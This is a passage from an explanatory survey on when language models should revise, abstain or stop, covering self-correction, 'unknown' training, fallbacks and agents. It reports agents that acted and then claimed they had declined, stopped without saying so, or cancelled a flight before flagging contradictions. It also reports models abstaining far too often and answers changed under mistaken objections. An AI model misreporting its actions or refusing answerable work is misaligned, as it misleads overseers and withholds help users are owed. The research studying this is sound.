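The same threshold works for every round if a better program leads to a next version that is at least as good on average, and if the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. Under these conditions, if the next round isn't worth running, no later round will be either, so the number of rounds left doesn't matter. Hammar and colleagues estimated the expected improvements from 50 coding tasks, and their proof assumes that both conditions hold exactly.

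They then tested the rule on another 50 tasks with three models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. For every model and every value of β they tried, the threshold balanced quality and cost better than any fixed limit from one to six rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. These results depend on having a test suite to score each program. Without one, the system couldn't identify the best version, and a later revision could make the program worse.

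Writing tasks usually have no such test, but a system can stop when the edits become small. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 machine learning abstracts ten times each. They propose stopping after two consecutive revisions that each change less than 2% of the text, measured by edit distance, and change the word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts met this condition, most within the first few revisions.

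Revision seems to have improved the abstracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the final version better for all ten abstracts it judged and found no change in meaning. This is weak evidence because it comes from only ten abstracts and one model judge. Small edits also show only that the text has nearly stopped changing, and it could still be wrong.

A better first prompt sometimes makes revision unnecessary. Huang and colleagues reexamined a constrained-writing task on which an earlier study had reported large gains from self-correction. They put the full requirements into the first prompt instead of leaving some for the feedback stage. The first response then scored 81.8, higher than any revised version in the earlier study, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

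### Returning to the earlier answer

A system can also let the model revise and then restore the old answer if the new one looks worse. CyberCorrect, the system that Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, built around GPT-4, uses an error score for this:

$$s = 0.4\,(\text{disagreement}) + 0.35\,(\text{doubt}) + 0.25\,(\text{failed logic check})$$

Disagreement is the share of five sampled answers that differ from the most common one. Doubt is one minus the model's lowest stated confidence in any step. The last term is 1 if the model judges that some step doesn't follow from the one before, and 0 otherwise.

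In one example, a store takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price, and GPT-4 gives the total discount as 35%. Three of five samples agree, the lowest confidence is 35%, and a step fails the logic check, so the score is 0.16 + 0.23 + 0.25 = 0.64. This is above the 0.3 cutoff, so the system requests a targeted correction and gets the right answer, 32%. If the correction had raised the score by more than 0.1, the system would have returned to the earlier version.

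On 440 reasoning tasks, accuracy was 79.8% with this rollback rule and 77.1% without it. Revisions appeared to make things worse on 8.2% of tasks with the rule and 15.6% without it. But the error score that triggers the rollback also determines whether a revision counts as making things worse, so the difference in accuracy, about 12 tasks, is better evidence. GPT-4 helped create the tasks, and most contained a deliberately planted error, so revision had more to fix than it would in ordinary use. A confident but wrong revision could also lower the error score and replace a right answer.

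The order in which answers are listed can affect whether a model keeps the original. Reitich had Qwen 2.5 choose among four answers to each of 200 GSM8K questions. It chose the original 79% of the time when that answer came first, but only 28% after Reitich shuffled the order. Shuffling raised the estimated correction rate from 26% to 35% and the estimated corruption rate from 2% to 8%. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of only five questions. A designer who always lists the original answer first may be making the model more likely to keep it without realizing.

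### When the user objects

Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no evidence, but can set off the false-correction loop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, found that self-correction can make models waver even on simple factual questions.

The wording of the challenge also matters. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Llama-2 initially answered 62% of GSM8K questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 43.5% after a request to report serious problems with the answer, but only to 58% after a request to verify and explain it. On CommonSenseQA, the request to verify lowered accuracy more, so a gentler prompt doesn't reliably prevent the loss.

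Contrary advice gives the model a specific alternative answer. Mistral's wrong solutions probably influenced Llama 3.2 in this way, although Reitich's experiment didn't test why the answers changed. A person who says "I thought it was 1931" may have a similar effect.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. That makes 60 justified objections and 90 mistaken ones, even though users are much more likely to object when the model is wrong. If the model changes its answer after every objection and corrects half of the wrong answers users objected to, it fixes 30 answers and makes 90 right answers wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 84%.

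Now suppose an objection only triggers a check that rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If every rejected answer changes and half of the wrong ones become right, the system corrects 24 answers and makes four or five right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to about 92%. The objection helps the system choose which answers to check, even though it doesn't identify the right answer.

### What freezing an answer costs

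A rule that kept Mistral from revising its arithmetic answers would have preserved 10 right answers but prevented 263 corrections. A developer who counted only the preserved answers would miss those corrections.

Ignoring user feedback can likewise leave flaws unfixed. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions made with and without user feedback. On naturalistic examples, feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures cover only flawed responses, so they don't measure how often mistaken feedback might corrupt right answers.

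A model that is allowed to revise its answer may still fail to use a valid correction. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction*. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and, for some datasets, a full solution, explained what was wrong without revealing the final answer. The model being tested then tried again, up to ten times, and stopped once it was right, so revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

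Accuracy rose quickly at first and then leveled off. Even the best models ended below the accuracy they could have reached by using all the sound feedback, by 15 to 25 points on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points on GPQA. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, a model grader attributed between 62.8% and 100% of the remaining errors to resistance to feedback, depending on the dataset. Some of these percentages probably describe only a few errors, since AIME 2024 has just 30 problems.

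"Resistance" may also include cases where a model understands the feedback but can't carry it out. No model got more than 20% right on a task that required applying base-16 multiplication rules to ordinary decimal numbers, even with feedback based on a worked solution. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, initial confidence had no significant correlation with final accuracy for the two Llama 4 models tested, so a confidence cutoff wouldn't have identified the errors that persisted.

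Models often repeated an earlier answer, even on multiple-choice questions where feedback had ruled it out. Jiang and colleagues generated 25 new answers at a time and discarded any that had already failed. This raised accuracy, but it still fell short. When all 25 had already failed, their procedure picked one at random, but a system that can abstain should return "unknown" instead.

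## Getting a model to answer "unknown" when it should

Developers can ask for "unknown" in the prompt, train the model to be more likely to write it, or use a separate program to replace the model's answer with it. How well each approach works depends partly on why the system lacks an answer. A user who left out a detail needs a different reply from one who asked about a fact the model never learned.

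### Reasons for "unknown"

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively, along with ordinary questions that it should. Its unanswerable questions are of six overlapping types, five of which fall roughly into three groups.

| Reason | Types in AbstentionBench | Example | Useful output |
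|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Missing context; unclear intent | "When did he take office?", about a politician who held two offices | The missing detail, or a question asking for it |
| Missing knowledge | Events after the model's training | The date is in a county record the model has never seen | "Unknown", and where to look |
| No settled answer | No agreed answer; answers that depend on viewpoint | "Was he a good treasurer?" | A statement that people disagree, and the main views |

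The sixth type, a false premise, needs a correction. If the user asks when the politician resigned, but he died in office, the reply should say so.

A model that answers only "unknown" can leave out something useful. In one *AbstentionBench* question, a dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. A good reply would explain how to calculate the dose and ask for the weight. The benchmark counts partial answers like this as abstention.

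A system can separately record different reasons for not answering. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second model to label each reply "answer", "unanswerable" or "abstain", where "unanswerable" means the model gave insufficient information as its reason for not answering. The second model applies this label even if the question was answerable, so the label records the stated reason, which may be wrong.

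### Asking in the prompt

Without special instructions, models in *AbstentionBench* did well only on questions with no known answer. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained ranged from nearly all on one such dataset to nearly none on a medical one. Size made almost no difference, as Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar averages. When models did abstain, they were usually right to, so the main problem was too little abstention. (A small Llama model judged the replies, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.)

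Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the ordinary models they came from. Abstention also fell on math and science questions, the main focus of reasoning training. Giving one of the models up to 4,096 reasoning tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

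The models often detected the problem. Their reasoning traces expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, and they sometimes invented the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally detect, to some degree, whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. A likely cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. In Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models, abstention fell after the training stage that used such rewards.

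Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt describing when a model should abstain. With this prompt, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often, without many more unnecessary abstentions. Xie and colleagues got worse results from their prompts on most of their question sets.

*AbstentionBench* tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,079 questions about images and documents. Nearly half were unanswerable because the researchers hid evidence, contradicted it or changed the question. Each model received either a standard prompt or a strongly worded one describing consequences for wrong answers.

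| Model and questions | Right on answerable questions, standard → strong | Abstained on unanswerable questions, standard → strong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, exam questions | 68.3% → 61.8% | 4.9% → 37.2% |
| GPT-5, long documents | 62.9% → 61.2% | 2.0% → 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, exam questions | 60.7% → 59.7% | 1.2% → 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long documents | 67.3% → 64.6% | 17.0% → 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, exam questions | 50.0% → 47.3% | 4.0% → 18.2% |
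| Qwen 2.5 32B, long documents | 58.2% → 59.8% | 3.6% → 37.9% |

The strong wording helped a lot, although accuracy sometimes fell by more than the 1% to 5% that the paper's text gives. On the exam questions, GPT-5 lost about 20 right answers and avoided about 90 wrong ones. That is a good result, but it depends on how many questions are unanswerable. If only 50 of 1,000 exam questions were unanswerable, GPT-5 would lose about 62 right answers and avoid about 44 wrong ones at the same rates.

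Claude also abstained more often when the problem with the evidence was more obvious. With the strong prompt and step-by-step reasoning, it abstained on 86% of document questions with missing evidence, but on only 38% of those with contradictory evidence. Hintsanen's wrapper had the same weakness, so contradictions seem to need a separate check.

### Stating the scoring rule

A prompt can also state how much a wrong answer matters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence target in test instructions, so that a single model could do well at every target by changing when it abstains. Kalai and colleagues later tested a version in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining *t*, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 match the penalties of three and nine for a wrong answer, at which all four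 frontier models scored worse than if they had always abstained.

A model may score badly because it misjudges its chance of being right or because it doesn't apply the threshold. A model that abstains more often isn't necessarily applying the threshold, since the prompt may simply remind it that it can abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tried to separate these effects by changing the threshold and the reply format independently. The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at three stages of training.

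Moon asked the models 500 short factual questions, with and without the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often they abstained on average.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At *t* = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but slightly lowered it in both formats. Someone who tested only the prompt with the added line would see over 90% abstention and might conclude that the models were being careful.

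The limited room for abstention to rise with the line doesn't explain the result. Abstention also fell without the line, and in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at a low threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one unless its estimate of *p* has changed. Without the added line, such reversals affected 13.5% of questions on average and 40% of questions for the worst version. Some may be due to noise or to the stated threshold changing the model's confidence.

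Moon then gave the model its own answer and the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. They scored 0.18 when the prompt described the choice without a real question. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions, but when they had to judge their own answers, how often they abstained still hardly changed with the threshold.

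Some models abstained far too often. With the added line, the final version of OLMo 3 behaved as if its chance of being right was below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so abstaining on all of them would withhold about 155 right answers. GPT-4o may have a similar problem at low thresholds. Moon, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%.

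The exact wording had large effects. At *t* = 0.75 and without the added line, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A prompt that allowed the model to abstain but gave no threshold produced 55%. A prompt can therefore increase abstention with little effort, but a developer shouldn't expect a number in it to work as a cutoff, at least for open models of this size.

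### Training with "I don't know" labels

Training can change how likely a model is to abstain without instructions in each prompt. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed adding an "I don't know" token to the model's vocabulary. Training shifts some of the model's probability from wrong tokens to the new one. A program can then read this token's probability instead of interpreting a sentence.

Refusal-aware tuning trains a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge with "I don't know" in ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues developed an early version, R-Tuning. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues built their version by sampling 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, replacing the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". These labels describe what one model knew at one time, so they can become wrong as training changes the model.

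This training can go badly wrong on other kinds of questions. After R-Tuning on factual questions, a Llama model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems and got only 2.4% right. The original model got 83.0% right and 16.3% wrong. Training therefore reduced wrong answers by about 10 percentage points and right answers by about 81. Much of the loss may have come from damage to the model's arithmetic, because similar training without "I don't know" labels cut its accuracy to 16.3%.

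### Rewards for three outcomes

*TruthRL* uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose eight attempts include two right answers, five wrong ones and one "unknown". The average reward is −3/8, so "unknown" becomes more likely. If five answers are right and two are wrong, the average is +3/8 and "unknown" becomes less likely.

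The reward for abstaining sets the point at which guessing stops being worthwhile. If abstaining earns *r*, the earlier threshold formula with *w* = 1 and *u* = *r* gives *p* = (1 + *r*)/2.

Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r* on factual questions for which the model also received retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Should answer when *p* is above | Right | Wrong | "Unknown" |
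|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for answering "unknown" from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of right ones. Raising it again, to +0.5, removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of right ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their score is right answers minus wrong ones, which is appropriate if a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, the model trained with +0.5 scores 50.5 − 3 × 15.8 = 3.1, and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6, which is less than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question.

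Before training, the model got 48.8% of these questions right and 43.5% wrong, so *TruthRL* improved both numbers. A fairer comparison is with the same model trained only for accuracy, which got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Compared with that model, the one trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining got 3.7 percentage points fewer questions right and 20.1 points fewer wrong.

A fixed reward for abstaining can still cause a model to abstain on everything. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so the reward for abstaining equals the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining break even. On math, where Qwen3-8B was right about 75% of the time, fixed rewards left its abstention near zero. Llama-3.1-8B was right only 19% of the time, and rewards of 0.5 or more pushed it toward abstaining on every question.

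If most questions are hard, the model can start abstaining on the easier ones too, even though in theory it should learn to abstain only when it would probably be wrong. This can happen because abstaining earns more than average on most questions, which can make the model more likely to abstain in general. Once all eight attempts at a question end in "unknown", they all earn the same reward, so those rewards don't push the model to start answering again.

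UCPO tries to prevent this by changing the incentive as the mix of attempts changes. It compares right and wrong answers only with each other, then multiplies the incentive for right answers by

$$\gamma = \frac{P_w}{P_u+P_w}(1-P_u) - \frac{P_r}{P_r+P_w}P_u$$

to set the incentive for "unknown". The *P*s are the shares of attempts that are right, wrong and "unknown". With two right answers, five wrong ones and one "unknown", γ is about 0.69, which encourages abstention. With two right, one wrong and five "unknown", it is about −0.35, which discourages it.

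This prevented the collapse, but the model still lost some useful answers. On two general multiple-choice tests, UCPO raised Llama's average selective accuracy from 43.9% to 58.6% but lowered its F1 score, which also penalizes excessive abstention, from 43.9 to 43.1. Training for accuracy alone raised F1 to 49.3.

Training can also fail to teach a model to follow a threshold. After Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at a new threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. When trained on four thresholds, it correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But with either version, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at a threshold of 0.75 made the model answer at least 93% of questions, up from 1% or 5% without the instruction. The first training method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so these results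 may partly reflect a difficulty with OLMo 3.

### Replacing the answer from outside

After the model answers, a separate program can replace low-confidence answers with "unknown". *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares this approach with training the model to abstain. It compares them at the same coverage (the share of questions answered), so that neither looks better just by abstaining more.

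Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. Training makes it abstain on 300 questions, 250 of which it previously got wrong, and corrects a net 35 errors among the rest. That leaves 115 errors in 700 answers, or 16.4%. An outside rule that abstained equally well but didn't change any answers would leave 150 errors, or 21.4%. The 5-point difference comes entirely from better answers, though it could be mistaken for better abstention.

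The real results are similar. *TruthRL* corrected a net 5.1% of its answers, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. The original model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which *TruthRL* abstained. The figure was 84.6% for an outside rule based on semantic entropy and 59.5% for one based on token probability, a weaker signal.

This suggests training the model only for accuracy and leaving abstention to an outside program. The table gives the average selective error of each trained method and of outside rules at the same coverage.

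| Trained method | Trained abstention | Outside rule, original model, semantic entropy | Outside rule, accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, reward of 0 | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The combined approach did clearly better than R-Tuning and UCPO, but only slightly better than *TruthRL*. Across all three rewards for abstaining, it had lower error than *TruthRL* in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and it did slightly worse on average with the two ordinary models.

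The stronger argument for an outside rule is that a developer can change its cutoff without retraining the model. The effect of changing the reward in training seems hard to predict. Raising *TruthRL*'s reward from −0.5 to +0.5 should have raised the break-even probability from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. In Wei and colleagues' own test, where the model had retrieved documents, coverage varied by 18 points. But an outside rule can't recover an answer that a model trained to abstain never wrote, so it can only reduce that model's coverage further.

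Moon's results show why control over coverage matters. An outside rule based on P(True), with scores recalibrated on labeled questions, let through answers to 46% of questions at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% to 9% at every threshold. At *t* = 0.5, the outside rule gave roughly 160 right answers and 70 wrong ones per 500 questions, compared with about 30 and 5 for the prompt. That is a clear improvement when a wrong answer lowers the score as much as a right one raises it. At 0.75, the difference in score was too small to tell which method was better.

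The outside rule also needs enough labeled questions, and they should resemble the questions it will be used on. For OLMo 3 at *t* = 0.75, the rule scored lower than abstaining on everything when calibrated on 100 questions, but higher when calibrated on 200. When Moon calibrated the rule on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure topics, the model answered too often at 0.75 and again scored lower than abstaining on everything.

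Another model can act as the outside program, but it may withhold many correct answers. In Madhusudhan and colleagues' tests with the standard prompt, adding a verifier raised Claude's abstention on unanswerable exam questions from 1.2% to 82.9%, but it also reduced correct answers on answerable questions from 60.7% to 38.2%. Letting the two models exchange feedback for up to three rounds gave similar results.

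The tests of P(True) and of the accuracy-trained models used factual questions that have answers, so they cover only cases where the model lacks the knowledge. A low score also doesn't show whether the program should ask for a detail, search for a record or explain a disagreement, so a useful "unknown" still needs a separate check for the reason, such as an "unanswerable" label.

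## What happens after a stop: people, fallback systems and agents

When a system returns "unknown", the question may go to a fallback (a person, a stronger model or a search) or go unanswered. The same stopping rule can raise or lower the number of right answers, depending on which of these happens.

### What the fallback is worth

In this invented example, a model would get 800 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. A stopping rule withholds 200 of its answers, 80 right and 120 wrong. A right answer is worth $10, a wrong one costs $30 and an unanswered question is worth nothing. The system can pass the 200 questions to a person who gets 90% of them right and charges $4 per question.

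| What happens to the 200 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers them | 800 | 200 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Nobody answers them | 720 | 80 | 200 | $4,800 |
| A person answers them | 900 | 100 | 0 | $5,200 |

Most of the gain comes from withholding the answers, and the person adds only $400. But the person answers 180 of the 200 questions correctly, 100 more than the model would have. If nobody handles those questions, the user loses the 80 right answers the model would have given.

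An answer from the person is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $30 = $6, so if the fee is above $6, the operator would do better to leave the questions unanswered. The withheld questions are probably harder than average, and someone who is usually 90% accurate might be right on only 80% of them. Each answer would then be worth $2 and cost $4. An operator should measure the fallback's accuracy on the questions the rule withholds, particularly if the fallback is another model that may make the same mistakes.

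A good fallback also raises the threshold for answering. If a right answer counts as 1, a wrong answer here has a penalty of *w* = 3, and passing a question on is worth *u* = ($6 − $4)/$10 = 0.2. The earlier formula gives a threshold of (3 + 0.2)/(1 + 3) = 80%, compared with 75% if nobody handles the question.

The fallback may also receive more cases than it can handle. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a system that looks for abnormalities in medical images. On images of the digestive tract, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the system kept only the quarter of cases it was most certain about. Experts would have to review the other three quarters, which held most of the abnormalities still to be found. The system detected only 61% of the abnormal cases among those it kept.

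### What an "unknown" should contain

The fallback can do its job more cheaply if the output explains why the system stopped. The "unknown" in the earlier state table lists the missing items and next steps. This version, for the question about the minor politician, adds a status and a reason:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Not answered | Prevents a program from treating the job as complete |
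| Reason | Two independent answers disagreed | Shows whether the problem lies with the question, the evidence or the model |
| Missing information | A dated record of the appointment | Tells the fallback what to look for |
| Next step | Passed to a researcher, who will check the county archive | Shows who is responsible now |

The "unknown" status needs its own field, separate from the answer. If the system writes "unknown" where the next program requires the year someone took office, that program may crash, store the word as a date, or leave a blank that someone later reads as "never took office". A program that checks only whether a reply arrived will count the question as answered.

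The log should record the question, the model version, the rule that caused the stop and its version, the confidence signal and the cutoff. It should also record who handled the question, how long that took, what it cost and what the right answer turned out to be. If the model had already written an answer, the log should keep it so that people can later count how many of the withheld answers were right.

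The person who takes over probably shouldn't see the withheld answer before forming a view. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, using questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Withheld answers are also wrong unusually often, so showing them to a reviewer could have a similar effect.

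### How people respond to "unknown"

People don't like being told that an AI is unable to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 adults in the United States rate an AI's replies to 18 questions. Some replies were true, some were false, and for most participants two or four said that the AI was unable to answer. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but still found them more satisfying than no answer.

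Giving a short reason for abstaining, such as conflicting information, helped when abstentions were rare. When two of 18 replies were abstentions, it raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

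The participants didn't choose the questions or have to act on the answers, so the experiment measures satisfaction rather than usefulness. Still, a developer who ranks models by user satisfaction would reward guessing, much as accuracy benchmarks do.

Abstention can also change how people use the answers they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions, each time choosing an option before seeing any advice from an AI. One group got advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when this was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

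| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own expertise highly (top 30%) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The fall among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups of participants probably isn't. Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first choice was wrong. The rate fell from 57% early on to 41% later for those who always got advice, and rose from 61% to 67% for those whose AI sometimes abstained.

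Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort, because self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that this reduction accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase.

The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound and it abstained at random, so the result shows how people react when an AI abstains, but doesn't test whether a stopping rule abstains at the right times. Self-rated experts also gave more correct answers when the AI sometimes abstained. If the advice were less reliable, however, people's greater willingness to accept it could lead to more errors.

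### Silence in the clinic

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 clinicians with no AI, with all of an AI's predictions, and with some potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. However, it increased false negatives, where the clinician misses a condition the patient has.

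Clinicians may have read a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. If so, a clear "not assessed" might help more than a blank space. The experiment also used the patients' true diagnoses to select which predictions to withhold, with some errors added on purpose. A system in use wouldn't have those diagnoses.

Simulations can miss how people react when a system withholds some predictions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) used a second model to withhold poor predictions in a simulated emergency department. In one version, the simulated clinicians accepted every prediction about patients who were elderly or severely ill or had complex medical needs, and 20% of the other predictions. Because this rule was fixed, the simulation couldn't show whether real clinicians would behave differently once some predictions were withheld.

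### Turning to a worse source

Users who get "unknown" can ask elsewhere. *Learning from AVA* (2026) collected reactions to AVA, an AI system for policy and development research that sometimes answers "I don't know". One user called this "half of the answer". Another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google". A third wanted AVA to suggest where to find the information, as a person would. These individual comments don't show how common each reaction is.

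If the next source always gives an answer, the user may end up worse off than with no source at all. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, people without AI got 28% of the film questions right and reported an average confidence of 30 out of 100. With access to the AI, they got 10% right and their confidence was 76.

Financial incentives made people with AI only slightly more likely to decline to answer. In a later experiment, people earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These payments raised the share of questions that people with AI declined to answer from 2% to 8%, while people without AI declined 41% under the same payments.

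The film questions were designed to make the AI fail, so these figures don't measure how often AI is wrong in ordinary use. They also don't cover people who had just received an "unknown" from another system. But counting every "unknown" as an avoided error is probably too generous, because some users will then get the same wrong answer elsewhere. Naming a good source in the output is an easy way to make this less likely.

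### When an agent stops half-way

An agent is a language model that uses tools for tasks such as sending email, moving money or changing files. A chatbot that stops has only failed to answer, but an agent may already have done half the job. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a later one. If the agent cancels first and then finds no seats on the later one, stopping leaves the user with no flight. Doing nothing can be harmful too, for example if the task was to pay a tax bill by midnight.

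The value of stopping therefore changes during the task, and the threshold should change with it. Suppose changing the flights correctly is worth 1 and getting it wrong is worth −9. Before the cancellation, stopping is worth 0, so the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 90%. After the cancellation, stopping leaves the user stranded, which is worth −5, so the threshold falls to (9 − 5)/(1 + 9) = 40%. An agent that kept the 90% threshold after the cancellation would sometimes leave the user stranded when continuing would be better on average.

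An agent should avoid this position by first doing everything it can undo, such as searching for seats and placing a hold, and running the strictest check just before the first step it can't undo. If it stops later than that, it needs to report which steps it has completed and which of them it can reverse.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline or ask about the other, which differs by one change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

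The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. These nearly equal scores hide a large difference. Gemini completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have and correctly abstained on 65.4% of the others. For Opus, the figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. If 50 of 1,000 tasks called for abstention, Opus would stop about 7 more of them than Gemini but complete about 133 fewer of the rest. (Some of those 133 would be ordinary failures rather than needless stops.)

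When agents should have abstained, the runs ended in four ways:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and said so.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without objecting.
- In 17.8%, it took no critical action but never said that it had declined, so a user might not realize the task was unfinished.
- In 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it had declined.

The last two outcomes show why the status should come from the record of tool calls, not the agent's own account. Seven of the models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

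The agents often had the information they needed. In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem became visible only during the work, it had appeared in a tool's output before the agent went ahead. This resembles Sun's finding that a model could notice a missing answer and still choose the wrong action.

A check outside the model could help. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a tool call if the instructions are incomplete, a fact needs verifying or the agent lacks authority. The checkpoint then sends the task for clarification or limited checking, or hands it to someone else.

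### Telling agents when to quit

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried the simpler approach of telling agents in the prompt that they could quit. They tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and serious risks. Another model graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Offering the option alone raised average safety by 0.17. A longer prompt instructed the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its next actions or needed more information to act safely. The agent was not to quit if a definitely safe action was available or it could safely find out more. This prompt raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

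| Model | Safety, no quit option → longer prompt | Helpfulness, no quit option → longer prompt | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

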